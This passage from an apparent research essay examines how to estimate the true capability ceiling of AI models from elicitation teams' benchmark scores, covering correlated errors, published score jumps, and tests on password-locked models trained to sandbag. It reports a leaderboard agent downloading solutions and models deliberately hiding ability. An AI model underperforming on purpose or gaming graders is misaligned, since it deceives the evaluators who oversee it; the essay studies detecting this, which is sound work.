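| 0.2 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 7.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The effective number of teams for averages cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the corresponding minimum variance for votes, which remains however many agents take part. The effective number for the best score has no such limit, because each new team has its own Zᵢ and may outscore the others.

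The second number is the relevant one for headroom, but it looks more reassuring than it should. It measures how far the best team rises above the average and doesn't reflect how much Z₀ has shifted the whole panel's scores. In the example, a different draw of Z₀ would typically move all the scores up or down by σ√ρ, or 3.5 points, whether there are ten teams or a thousand.

A constant loss does not affect ρ. If teams always lose 12 points because none is allowed to fine-tune, μ is lower, but their scores could still be uncorrelated.

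### Why one panel cannot show the correlation

The spread of a single panel estimates σ√(1 − ρ), so many combinations of σ and ρ fit the same scores. If the standard deviation across teams is 5 points, σ could be 5 with a ρ of 0, 7.1 with a ρ of 0.5, or 10 with a ρ of 0.75. The scores can't distinguish these combinations because all the teams share a single draw of Z₀, and one draw isn't enough to estimate variation.

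Adding similar teams gives a more precise estimate of σ√(1 − ρ) but doesn't separate σ from ρ. Rerunning the agents only measures noise. Results from several models look more promising, since each model may suit the shared tools differently. But if every team scores poorly with one model, that model may just be weaker.

To estimate ρ, an analyst would need several groups of teams working on the same model, with each group sharing its own set of tools. The differences between the groups' average scores would show how much the tools matter. With only four groups, the estimate would still be rough, because the standard error of the estimated between-group variance would be about 80% of the true variance.

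### What teams share

A shared shortfall can arise in several ways:

- Teams that adapt the same open-source scaffold inherit its design, including how it shortens long outputs and when it gives up on a command.
- An evaluation framework, the software that presents the tasks and grades the answers, may impose the same time limits, tools and answer format on every agent.
- Teams copy prompts that worked for others, often on earlier models.
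- A customary token limit stops all the agents at the same point, as in UK AISI's hacking tests.
- Published advice can persuade everyone to skip the same technique. If the usual guides advise against fine-tuning, a panel may contain no team that tried it.
- Teams increasingly have coding assistants write their scaffolds, and two teams that use the same assistant may receive much the same design.

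Some evidence for the last of these comes from code that language models write for other purposes. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, C++ programs by the same model averaged 0.76 and those by different models 0.55. Keeping the prompt style the same raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03. A scaffold is larger and more open-ended than a contest solution, so its design could vary more, but rewording the request may not add much variety.

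All the teams also share the model under test. Many of its weaknesses are part of the ceiling because no permitted method would overcome them. Others are habits that better elicitation could correct, such as submitting an answer without checking it. If no team corrects such a habit, it adds to the shared shortfall, but it looks the same in the scores as a weakness that no permitted method would overcome.

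### How independent teams fail together

Teams can fail on the same tasks without sharing any tools. Engineers found this in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification and the system adopts the majority's answer. The majority was supposed to outvote one team's mistake, provided the programs failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is almost never true, even when the teams have no contact. For each task x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible teams that would fail it. If n teams come at random from this population, the chance that they all fail task x is θ(x)ⁿ. For a task chosen at random, the chance is the average of θⁿ over all the tasks. With two teams, this is

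P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is zero only if every task is equally hard.

Suppose half the tasks on a test defeat a team 90% of the time and the other half defeat it 10% of the time. Each team then fails half the tasks on average. If failures were independent, five teams would all fail 0.5⁵ of the tasks, or 3%. The actual figure is

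½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ = 0.295,

or 30%. Nearly all of these are hard tasks, so a sixth team would solve about 10% of them, although it solves 50% of tasks overall. An analyst who assumed independence would expect it to solve half of the tasks that had defeated the first five.

In this example, the teams share nothing except the test. Their total scores are independent because they all attempt the same mixture of hard and easy tasks, and one team's luck does not affect another's. Two teams' outcomes still have a correlation of 0.64 across tasks, but this is a different quantity from ρ, the correlation between total scores. Using 0.64 as ρ in the formula for averages would wrongly make ten teams worth only 1.5. The high correlation across tasks means that after one team fails a task, a second team's failure on it adds little information.

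The effect can be much larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.37%, so when one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

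Littlewood and colleagues also point out that a task's difficulty depends on how the teams work. If no team gives its agent a debugger, a task that requires one has a θ of 1 and looks impossible. The Eckhardt–Lee model therefore does not distinguish tasks that are hard for the AI model from tasks that are hard only with the usual tools. Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to cover teams whose different methods make different tasks hard.

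### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on one million simulated inputs.

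The programs were individually very reliable, with six never failing and an average failure rate of 0.07%. But two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which were about 3,000 miles apart.

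Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the programs were small class exercises, that the testing was inadequate and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson responded that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided. Programs can fail on the same input because of quite different faults, as many of theirs had. Experience did not guarantee independence either, since one participant with more than ten years of professional programming experience made errors whose failures correlated with those of a student who had never worked as a programmer.

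The strongest evidence in Knight and Leveson's favour is a later NASA study, which tested 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. It also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that ran it. The critics were right that one small program cannot settle how useful the technique is, but Knight and Leveson had not claimed it could. In their own data, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% for single programs to 0.004% for majority votes among three, so the extra programs were valuable despite the dependence.

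Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used the original specification with five scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode), 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on the million inputs. There were 429 inputs on which two or more of the other 21 programs failed, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

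Changing the scaffold made only a modest difference to how often programs failed on the same inputs. Two failing programs from the same scaffold failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65%), compared with 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different scaffolds. These identical failures came mainly from a single geometrical mistake. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, but the specification required the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same.

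This result is a reason not to count different scaffolds in an elicitation panel as independent teams. Agents from different companies, running different models, made the same mistake, and their programs passed the same acceptance test despite it. But the experiment covers one small program, and each combination produced only one version. None of the programs that passed the acceptance test but still failed came from Codex, so the choice of agent made some difference.

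### Correlated errors in language models

The closest estimate of an effective number for teams using the same model comes from a simulated prediction market. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten agents, all copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The agents' errors had an average correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4 independent ones. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents.

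The correlation between one model's repeated answers seems to come partly from training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of another model before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion.

Ten elicitation teams are probably equivalent to more than 1.4 independent teams. They make many more choices than ten copies of a model with the same instructions. The 1.4 figure also applies to averages, and for the best of ten scores, a correlation of 0.70 would correspond to an effective number of three. The correlation was calculated across questions, and the example with hard and easy tasks shows that this can produce a correlation of 0.64 between teams that share no tools. Finally, the questions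 came from a test of popular misconceptions, and Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the correlation.

Results differ on how much varying the prompts helps. When Begin and colleagues gave the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number from 1.6 to about 2. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming experiment, varying the prompts made almost no difference. When three programs used the same prompt style, a majority vote among them achieved 41% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When the styles differed, it achieved 44%. Using the same model for all three reduced the figure to 27%. But the prompt styles in that experiment were limited to requests for a direct solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. Assigning roles may change a model's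 answers more, at least on questions about misconceptions.

The teams in an elicitation panel must use the same model, so they lack the source of variety that mattered most in both experiments. But even different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed 71 models on a multiple-choice test with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

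The agreement appears even stronger in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to give probabilities for 568 events, and the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome. A surprising event therefore gives all three models a large error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

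Correlated errors harm a vote much more than they harm the best result. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language models grading other models' answers were equivalent to about two independent judges, and that using more than five brought almost no benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since the test was multiple-choice. Still, the contrast resembles the one between the two effective numbers, because a panel can be nearly useless for averaging and still contain a member that succeeds where the others fail.

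### Shared errors or hard questions

These measurements all compare the observed agreement with a baseline for independent models, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. The earlier baselines accounted for each model's accuracy but treated all questions as equally difficult. Jo and colleagues added a difficulty for every answer option, so that an especially tempting wrong answer counted as hard to reject. Most of the excess correlation then disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

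This could mean that the models were never very dependent and just found the same questions hard. But Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share also makes a question look hard. They prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement without dependence between the models.

A second experiment shows how this can hide a real dependence. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their training, the excess correlation almost vanished. The method had classified many questions as extremely easy or extremely hard. As they added models from other companies, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's had missed, the difficulty estimates became less extreme and the correlation between OpenAI's models reappeared. Shared errors are therefore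 hardest to detect in a group of similar members.

When every team in an elicitation panel has the same tools, a problem that requires a tool they all lack can look too hard for the model. ChatGPT Agent, the only entrant with web search, was also the only one to solve 14 of the FrontierMath problems. Without it, those problems would have looked too hard for the models of the time, and the other entrants' failures on them would not have counted as excess agreement.

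Jo and colleagues recommend choosing baselines on theoretical grounds and checking whether the conclusion holds under several. On the leaderboard with mostly open-weight models, they found two clusters of models that did not correspond to overall accuracy or particular subjects but more closely matched the models' developers and families. This pattern is better evidence of shared errors than a high average correlation.

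It would also help to measure task difficulty without using the teams' results, for example with the human time estimates for SWE-bench tasks. If all the teams fail several tasks that a person could finish in 15 minutes, a shared limitation is a plausible explanation, and the agents' logs are the next place to look. The estimates are an imperfect guide, though, because some tasks that are quick for people are hard for AI models whatever tools they use.

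## When outsiders beat the developer's reported score

A panel's scores can't reveal a shortfall that all its teams share, but a much higher score obtained later from the same model can. Published cases show how much headroom a respectable first score can leave. They count only if the later team used the same version of the model on the same tasks, and some well-known examples don't meet that condition. In many of them, the first score also came from the test's makers rather than the model's developer.

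### Three older examples

Petrov and Volkov justify their hacking contests with two earlier cases of weak elicitation. One is CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark that Meta published in April 2024. It showed the model the source code of a program and asked for an input that would exploit or crash it, with no room for written reasoning. About two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, tried the same tasks with a scaffold called Naptime. It let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python, use a debugger and have its answers checked. The results for GPT-4 Turbo show where the gains came from:

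| Setup | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's result | 5% | 16% |
| Meta's prompt plus a crash detector, one attempt | – | 32% |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts (with the crash detector for memory corruption) | 20% | 42% |
| Naptime, one attempt | 71% | 36% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% |

Naptime is usually said to have raised scores from 5% to 100% on buffer overflow tasks and from 24% to 76% on memory corruption tasks, but the 24% belongs to a different model. On the buffer overflow tasks, most of the gain came from the tools and the room to reason. On memory corruption, better crash detection alone doubled the score, and a single Naptime attempt added only 4 points to that. Most of the remaining gain came from making 20 attempts. Counting the best attempt was legitimate because Naptime can detect a crash without an answer key. Some of the memory corruption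 tasks had an unintended shortcut, and removing it lowered the final score from 76% to 55%.

A small change could matter as much as the tools. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% on the buffer overflow tasks with 20 Naptime attempts, and 72% after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Petrov and Volkov's other case is InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking challenges on which they say GPT-4o went from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation. For the later score, they were careful to quote the result for GPT-4o alone instead of the paper's headline 95%. But their source for the 40% dates from 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the first score probably belongs to an older model. If so, an unknown part of the 52-point gain comes from the change of model.

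Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on SWE-bench Verified are similarly hard to compare, because Anthropic used the same name for two versions and the leaderboard's tags do not always distinguish them. The June 2024 version scored 33%, and Anthropic reported 49% for the October 2024 version. The best of the nine scaffolds in the SWE-bench audit solved 63%, which would be a gain of 14 points if it used the October version.

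### Puzzles and games

ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI, publishes costs and verifies some outside entries, so its cases are easier to check. Its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles require the solver to infer a rule from a few worked examples. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on them at $0.81 per task. Poetiq, an AI lab, put the model in a loop that proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. This scored 54% at about $31 per task, and ARC Prize (2025) verified the score.

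Poetiq announced its preliminary result on 20 November 2025, two days after Google released the model. The system cost 38 times as much per task as the plain model, but Google's expensive reasoning mode, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at $77.16 per task, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq had therefore beaten Google's best entry for less than half the price. It also reported a similar score with Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 37.6% without Poetiq's loop. Newer models soon scored far higher, with Claude Opus 5 reaching 90.4% in July 2026.

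The gains were larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which an agent must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 36.08% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with an official baseline of 0.25%. Symbolica's run cost $1,005, and the baseline run cost $8,900. Symbolica's score was unverified and came from the 25 public games.

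Claude Opus 5's score made a similar jump. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an official score of 30.16%, though ARC Prize tested the model at only one effort setting because time was short. NVIDIA later completed all 183 levels of the public games with the same model and scored 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same result, using little more than a command line, text search and files.

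The scaffolds account for only part of the 70-point difference. NVIDIA presents the result in its subtitle as a rise from 30% to 100%, but warns in the post that the reasoning setting and evaluation setup also differed. Developers can study the public games and adjust their agents to them, which is much harder with the semi-private set that ARC Prize uses for headline scores.

ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra avoid these problems, since one organisation ran both setups on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

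| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With the developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The second harness cost less at every effort setting, so a larger budget cannot explain the gain. In this case, the developer's tools produced a much higher score than the independent tester's standard ones. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness so that it can compare all models under the same minimal conditions. Its 62.7% therefore reflects a narrower set of permitted methods and should not go into a panel of teams that were trying for the maximum score.

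The low scores seem to come mainly from a lack of memory. NVIDIA's agent carries what it has learned from one step to the next, and Strands Agents keeps a searchable log of the whole game. Strands took this idea from *PRO-LONG* (2026), a scaffold that came within 2 to 4 points of the strongest earlier ones on the public games while using about a fifth as many tokens. NVIDIA notes that its experiment does not isolate the effect of memory, but ARC Prize's comparison for Astra nearly does.

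### Open mathematics problems

Outside users solved a FrontierMath open problem with GPT-5.4 Pro after Epoch AI had tried the same model without success. This is a weaker case than it looks, because Epoch AI had not claimed to be near a ceiling. In *FrontierMath*, which announced the benchmark, Epoch AI describes trying earlier models with simple prompts in web apps. The models sometimes recognised a problem as open and gave up. Epoch AI says there that the best way to elicit solutions is unclear and invites others to try harder.

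Luck may also explain part of this case. Epoch AI later gave several models four attempts each in a new scaffold. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved the problem twice, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and three older models never did, according to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*. If a model succeeds on half its attempts, one failure is weak evidence of poor elicitation. This case also involves only one problem, which Epoch AI removed from the benchmark in July 2026 because it was not notable enough.

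A later experiment better shows how much extra effort helps, because it includes the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and required a formal proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the official run, which allowed one attempt and $300 per problem. The total rose to five with repeated attempts, larger budgets and variations in the agent. The official run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

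The three additional solutions cost at least $363, $405 and $617, all over $300, so the extra attempts raised the score for a larger budget but showed no headroom at the official one. All 172 completed extra attempts at 56 other problems failed.

The number of problems solved by anyone had reached 17 by 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, so they may not show headroom in the model that Adamczewski and Bloom tested.

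### When a new scaffold adds nothing

Some careful comparisons found no gain at all. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether the developers' coding agents beat METR's own general scaffolds. The measure was the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR then resampled its data many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead:

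- With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, which is practically a coin toss.
- With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe in 14.5% of the samples. If anything, it was worse.

Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed its result, and earlier tests with other models had also shown no major improvement. METR suggests that these agents are mostly designed to work with a human who checks in, but no human is available during its tasks. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR thinks that more prompting against giving up early could bring moderate gains, so the null result applies to the agents in roughly their default setup.

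Adamczewski and Bloom's agent could delegate work to subagents and search 476,000 mathematics papers. They also mention that, on a different set of open conjectures, neither feature had improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools. GPT-5 Pro likewise scored the same in two setups on FrontierMath Tier 4.

The large gains mostly occurred where the first setup lacked something basic, such as room to reason, a debugger or memory. METR's simple scaffold already had the basics, so a more elaborate one had less to add. This suggests that we may learn more about how much headroom remains by inspecting the first setup than by looking at its score. However, the cases are few and are not a random sample.

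### What a later record measures

A developer's score is usually one team's result, while a later record is the best result from any team, so the record would tend to be higher even if the outsiders were no better at elicitation. Suppose a developer and 19 outside teams are equally skilled and their scores have a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 scores will be about 9 points above the developer's on average (1.87 × 5), and an outsider will hold the record 95% of the time.

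If those differences are not just luck, the 9 points are headroom above the developer's score. But they are not evidence that the developer did a poor job, and they do not show how much headroom remains above the record. An analyst who already has 20 teams' scores should expect a much smaller gain from the next team than one who has only the developer's score.

Outside teams may also spend more. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) gives the standard allowance on its Open Problems as four attempts per problem, with a million output tokens for each, but outsiders have no such limit. A fair comparison would report the best score at each of several budgets, which ARC Prize's cost figures partly allow. Poetiq's 54% shows that Gemini 3 Pro had at least 23 points of headroom at $31 per task, but doesn't show how much it had at $0.81.

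### Failures that nobody publishes

A team that spends weeks on a scaffold without beating the developer's score has little to announce. Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says of AI results in mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Without the failures, a collection of before-and-after cases cannot show how often outsiders find headroom or how much they typically find.

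The bias can be large even if everyone reports honestly. For example, 100 teams might each try to improve on a published score, with gains that have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. If only teams that gain more than 5 points publish, about 16 results will appear, with an average gain of 7.6 points. A reader who saw only those 16 would conclude that outside teams usually find a lot of headroom.

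Even organisations that record failures do not always display them. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* notes that the website stopped showing failed AI attempts in June 2026. An archived copy of its hypergraph problem page still lists GPT-5.2 Pro's failures, including one on an easier warm-up version with a known solution. A fixed list of problems does at least provide what Epoch AI calls a "denominator" for successes.

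Invalid gains add to the bias because a leaked answer or a gamed grader can produce the kind of jump that gets attention, as happened on Terminal-Bench. The most informative cases are therefore those where the same testers report every result, such as ARC Prize's comparison for Astra, METR's null results and the repeated attempts at the Erdős problems.

### How current academic evaluations are

The 2026 audit *Frontier Lag* searched systematically for papers that test language models, rather than using hand-picked cases. It found 18,574 papers from 2022 to April 2026 and scored the models they tested on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a value of 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of testing, a gap about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap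 was growing by about 4 points a year.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the audit had to estimate most of the testing dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text stated a testing date. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main estimate, though these papers may have been more carefully done than the rest.

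This gap is between different models, so it doesn't measure headroom in any one of them. The audit's findings on methods are more relevant. Only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on, so readers often cannot tell whether a low score came from a serious attempt or a minimal setup. Yet about half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

*Frontier Lag* also illustrates how small losses could compound. If each of nine settings retains 95% of a model's performance, and the losses are independent, only 63% remains. A calculation with more realistic values leaves 12%, but four of its factors include a change of model as well as setup. The audit did not rerun any evaluations, and it cautions that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". It gives good reason to distrust a first score from an undocumented setup, but it does not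 show how much higher the same model would have scored with a better one.

### Whether early spread predicted later gains

The published cases are not enough to answer this question. A test would need many models, each with scores from several teams and a later record. Nearly all the cases above had only one comparable first score, so there was no spread to measure. The SWE-bench groups come closest, but only three of those described earlier had six or more scaffolds, which is far too few to establish a correlation.

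ARC-AGI-3 shows that agreement between low scores can be misleading. At its launch, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored between 0.2% and 0.3% in the official tests. Symbolica reached 36% with Opus 4.6 the same day, though on the public games. Both official scores came from the same testing method, which gave the models little help.

GPT-6 Astra's six effort settings can stand in for a panel of elicitation teams, though they are not independent teams. In the standard harness, their scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, so the range estimator would give a reachable ceiling of about 72%, and the top-gap estimator would give 66%. With the developer's features, the model scored 99.9%. The range-based 95% upper limit of 99.8% was close to that score, but only because the interval was too wide to rule out much. The estimators made no allowance for a different harness, and the same limitation applies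 whenever all of an analyst's teams use the same one.

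## Testing the estimates where the ceiling is known

Measuring how often an estimator fails requires many estimates and a right answer to compare each one with, so a single case such as GPT-6 Astra's jump to 99.9% is not enough. An analyst can hide most of a large pool of scores and estimate the pool's best score from the rest. Alternatively, researchers can train a model to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then use the password to measure its full ability.

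### Hiding part of a pool

Suppose N teams have scored the same model on the same test. The analyst draws a small group of n teams, applies an estimator to their scores alone and compares the result with the best score in the whole pool. Repeating this for many groups gives three measures of error:

- Bias is the average difference between the estimate and the pool's best score.
- The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared difference, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.
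- Coverage is the share of groups whose 95% upper limit is at least as high as the pool's best score. It should be about 95%.

Lourie and colleagues did this kind of check when they extrapolated from 48 of 1,024 tuning runs. Their pool was far larger than any set of elicitation teams.

This test is flawed because the pool's best score is below the reachable ceiling, which makes a correct estimate look too high. If α is 5, the average gap between the best score and the ceiling is still 37% of the width with 100 teams. A group also has an n/N chance of including the pool's best team, and if it does, its estimate cannot come out too low.

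### Nine agents with the same model

Codesota's *Terminal-Bench*, a copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard from 27 April 2026, lists nine agents that used only Claude Opus 4.6:

| Submitted in 2026 | Agents and scores, in percent |
|---|---|
| February | Terminus-KIRA 74.7, TongAgents 71.9, Droid 69.9, Crux 66.9, Mux 66.5, Terminus 2 62.9 |
| March | ForgeCode 79.8, Capy 75.3, MAYA-V2 72.1 |

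The six February scores give a reachable ceiling of 77.1% with the range estimator and 77.5% with the top-gap estimator. The 95% upper limit is 84.4% with the range estimator and above 100% with the top-gap estimator.

ForgeCode then scored 79.8%, more than 2 points above both estimates. But Terminal-Bench had to rescore this agent because it had downloaded solutions. Wizwand, another list of results, gives its score as 81.8%, so the 79.8% may already include a correction. Without ForgeCode, the best March score is Capy's 75.3%, and both estimates are about 2 points too high. One disputed entry therefore determines whether the estimators seem to overshoot or undershoot.

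A later copy of the leaderboard, in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, favours the lower figure. ForgeCode is no longer in the top ten, and no other agent listed with Opus 4.6 is either. The tenth-place score is 77.3%, so no team using only this model had a higher score on the board by then.

The eight agents other than ForgeCode can form 70 different groups of four. The table compares three methods across all of them, first against the pool's best score of 75.3% and then against a supposed reachable ceiling of 77.1%, which is the range estimate from all eight:

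| Method | Average result | Bias against 75.3 | Root mean square error against 75.3 | Root mean square error against 77.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in the group, uncorrected | 74.4 | −0.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Range estimate | 77.5 | +2.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Top-gap estimate, α = 1 | 76.9 | +1.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

The uncorrected best is the most accurate method when judged against the pool's best score, but the least accurate if the reachable ceiling is really 77.1%. This check therefore favours methods that add too little when the pool is small. Both kinds of 95% limit covered 75.3% in all 70 groups, but half the groups included Capy, so their limits could not have missed it.

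Hiding scores also cannot reveal a problem that affects the whole pool. All nine teams used the version of the test that still had the faulty tasks. When Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed them, Claude Code with the same model, Opus 4.6, gained the most among the agents compared.

### Models with a password

With a planted ability, the researchers know the hidden score. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Someone who tries to recover the ability without the password can then be scored on

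(score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score),

the share of the hidden performance recovered.

The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and mathematics, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. When the task was to explain a mistake in code, models fine-tuned on reference answers still scored well below the level reached with the password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, worked for programming. It failed in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were almost no correct solutions to learn from.

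*The Elicitation Game* added a more resistant lock called circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal representations to differ when the password is absent. Prompting overcame both locks on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. Combining techniques helped, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

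Later tests on the same locked models do not all support that ranking. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tried several methods on locked versions of two Mistral models, the base model and one trained to follow instructions. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
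|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying the start of the answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Training adjustments to selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

Prompting clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning on the password-locked models. The fine-tuning may have had too little data, since Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main experiments, while Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for this type of question. Combining prompting with switching off selected attention heads (components that pass information between words) raised these scores by at most 1.4 points.

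Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) got much better results from fine-tuning in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Across eleven of their own password-locked models, fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the hidden performance on average, while random noise recovered at most 3%. Steering also worked when they set an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, rather than adding to the signal. This recovered 94% and 99% of the hidden performance on the two password-locked Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a Gemma model.

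However, Le and colleagues read the honest value from runs with the password, which an outside team would not have. A version that didn't use the password recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance. On a circuit-broken model they built, even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. The share a method recovers therefore depends heavily on the lock, the amount of data and what the team already knows.

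### When all the teams only prompt

Another experiment by Niyigaba and colleagues shows how far off the estimates can be when every team uses the same kind of method. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to answer science questions incorrectly and left the instruction in place while they tried to overcome it. The two prompting methods scored 10.8% and 12.6%. If two teams had reported those scores, the range and top-gap estimators would both have given a reachable ceiling of 14.4%, with a 95% upper limit of 47%. Fine-tuning with four demonstrations reached 80% on average.

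Real teams would delete such an instruction, so the example is relevant only if the model has a similar habit that no ordinary prompt removes. The method a panel is missing also isn't always fine-tuning. With Qwen3-32B on the same questions, the two prompting methods scored 87% and 90%, while both kinds of fine-tuning scored between 74% and 77%. If every team on a panel had only fine-tuned, their scores would have agreed closely, but they would have missed the higher scores that prompting reached.

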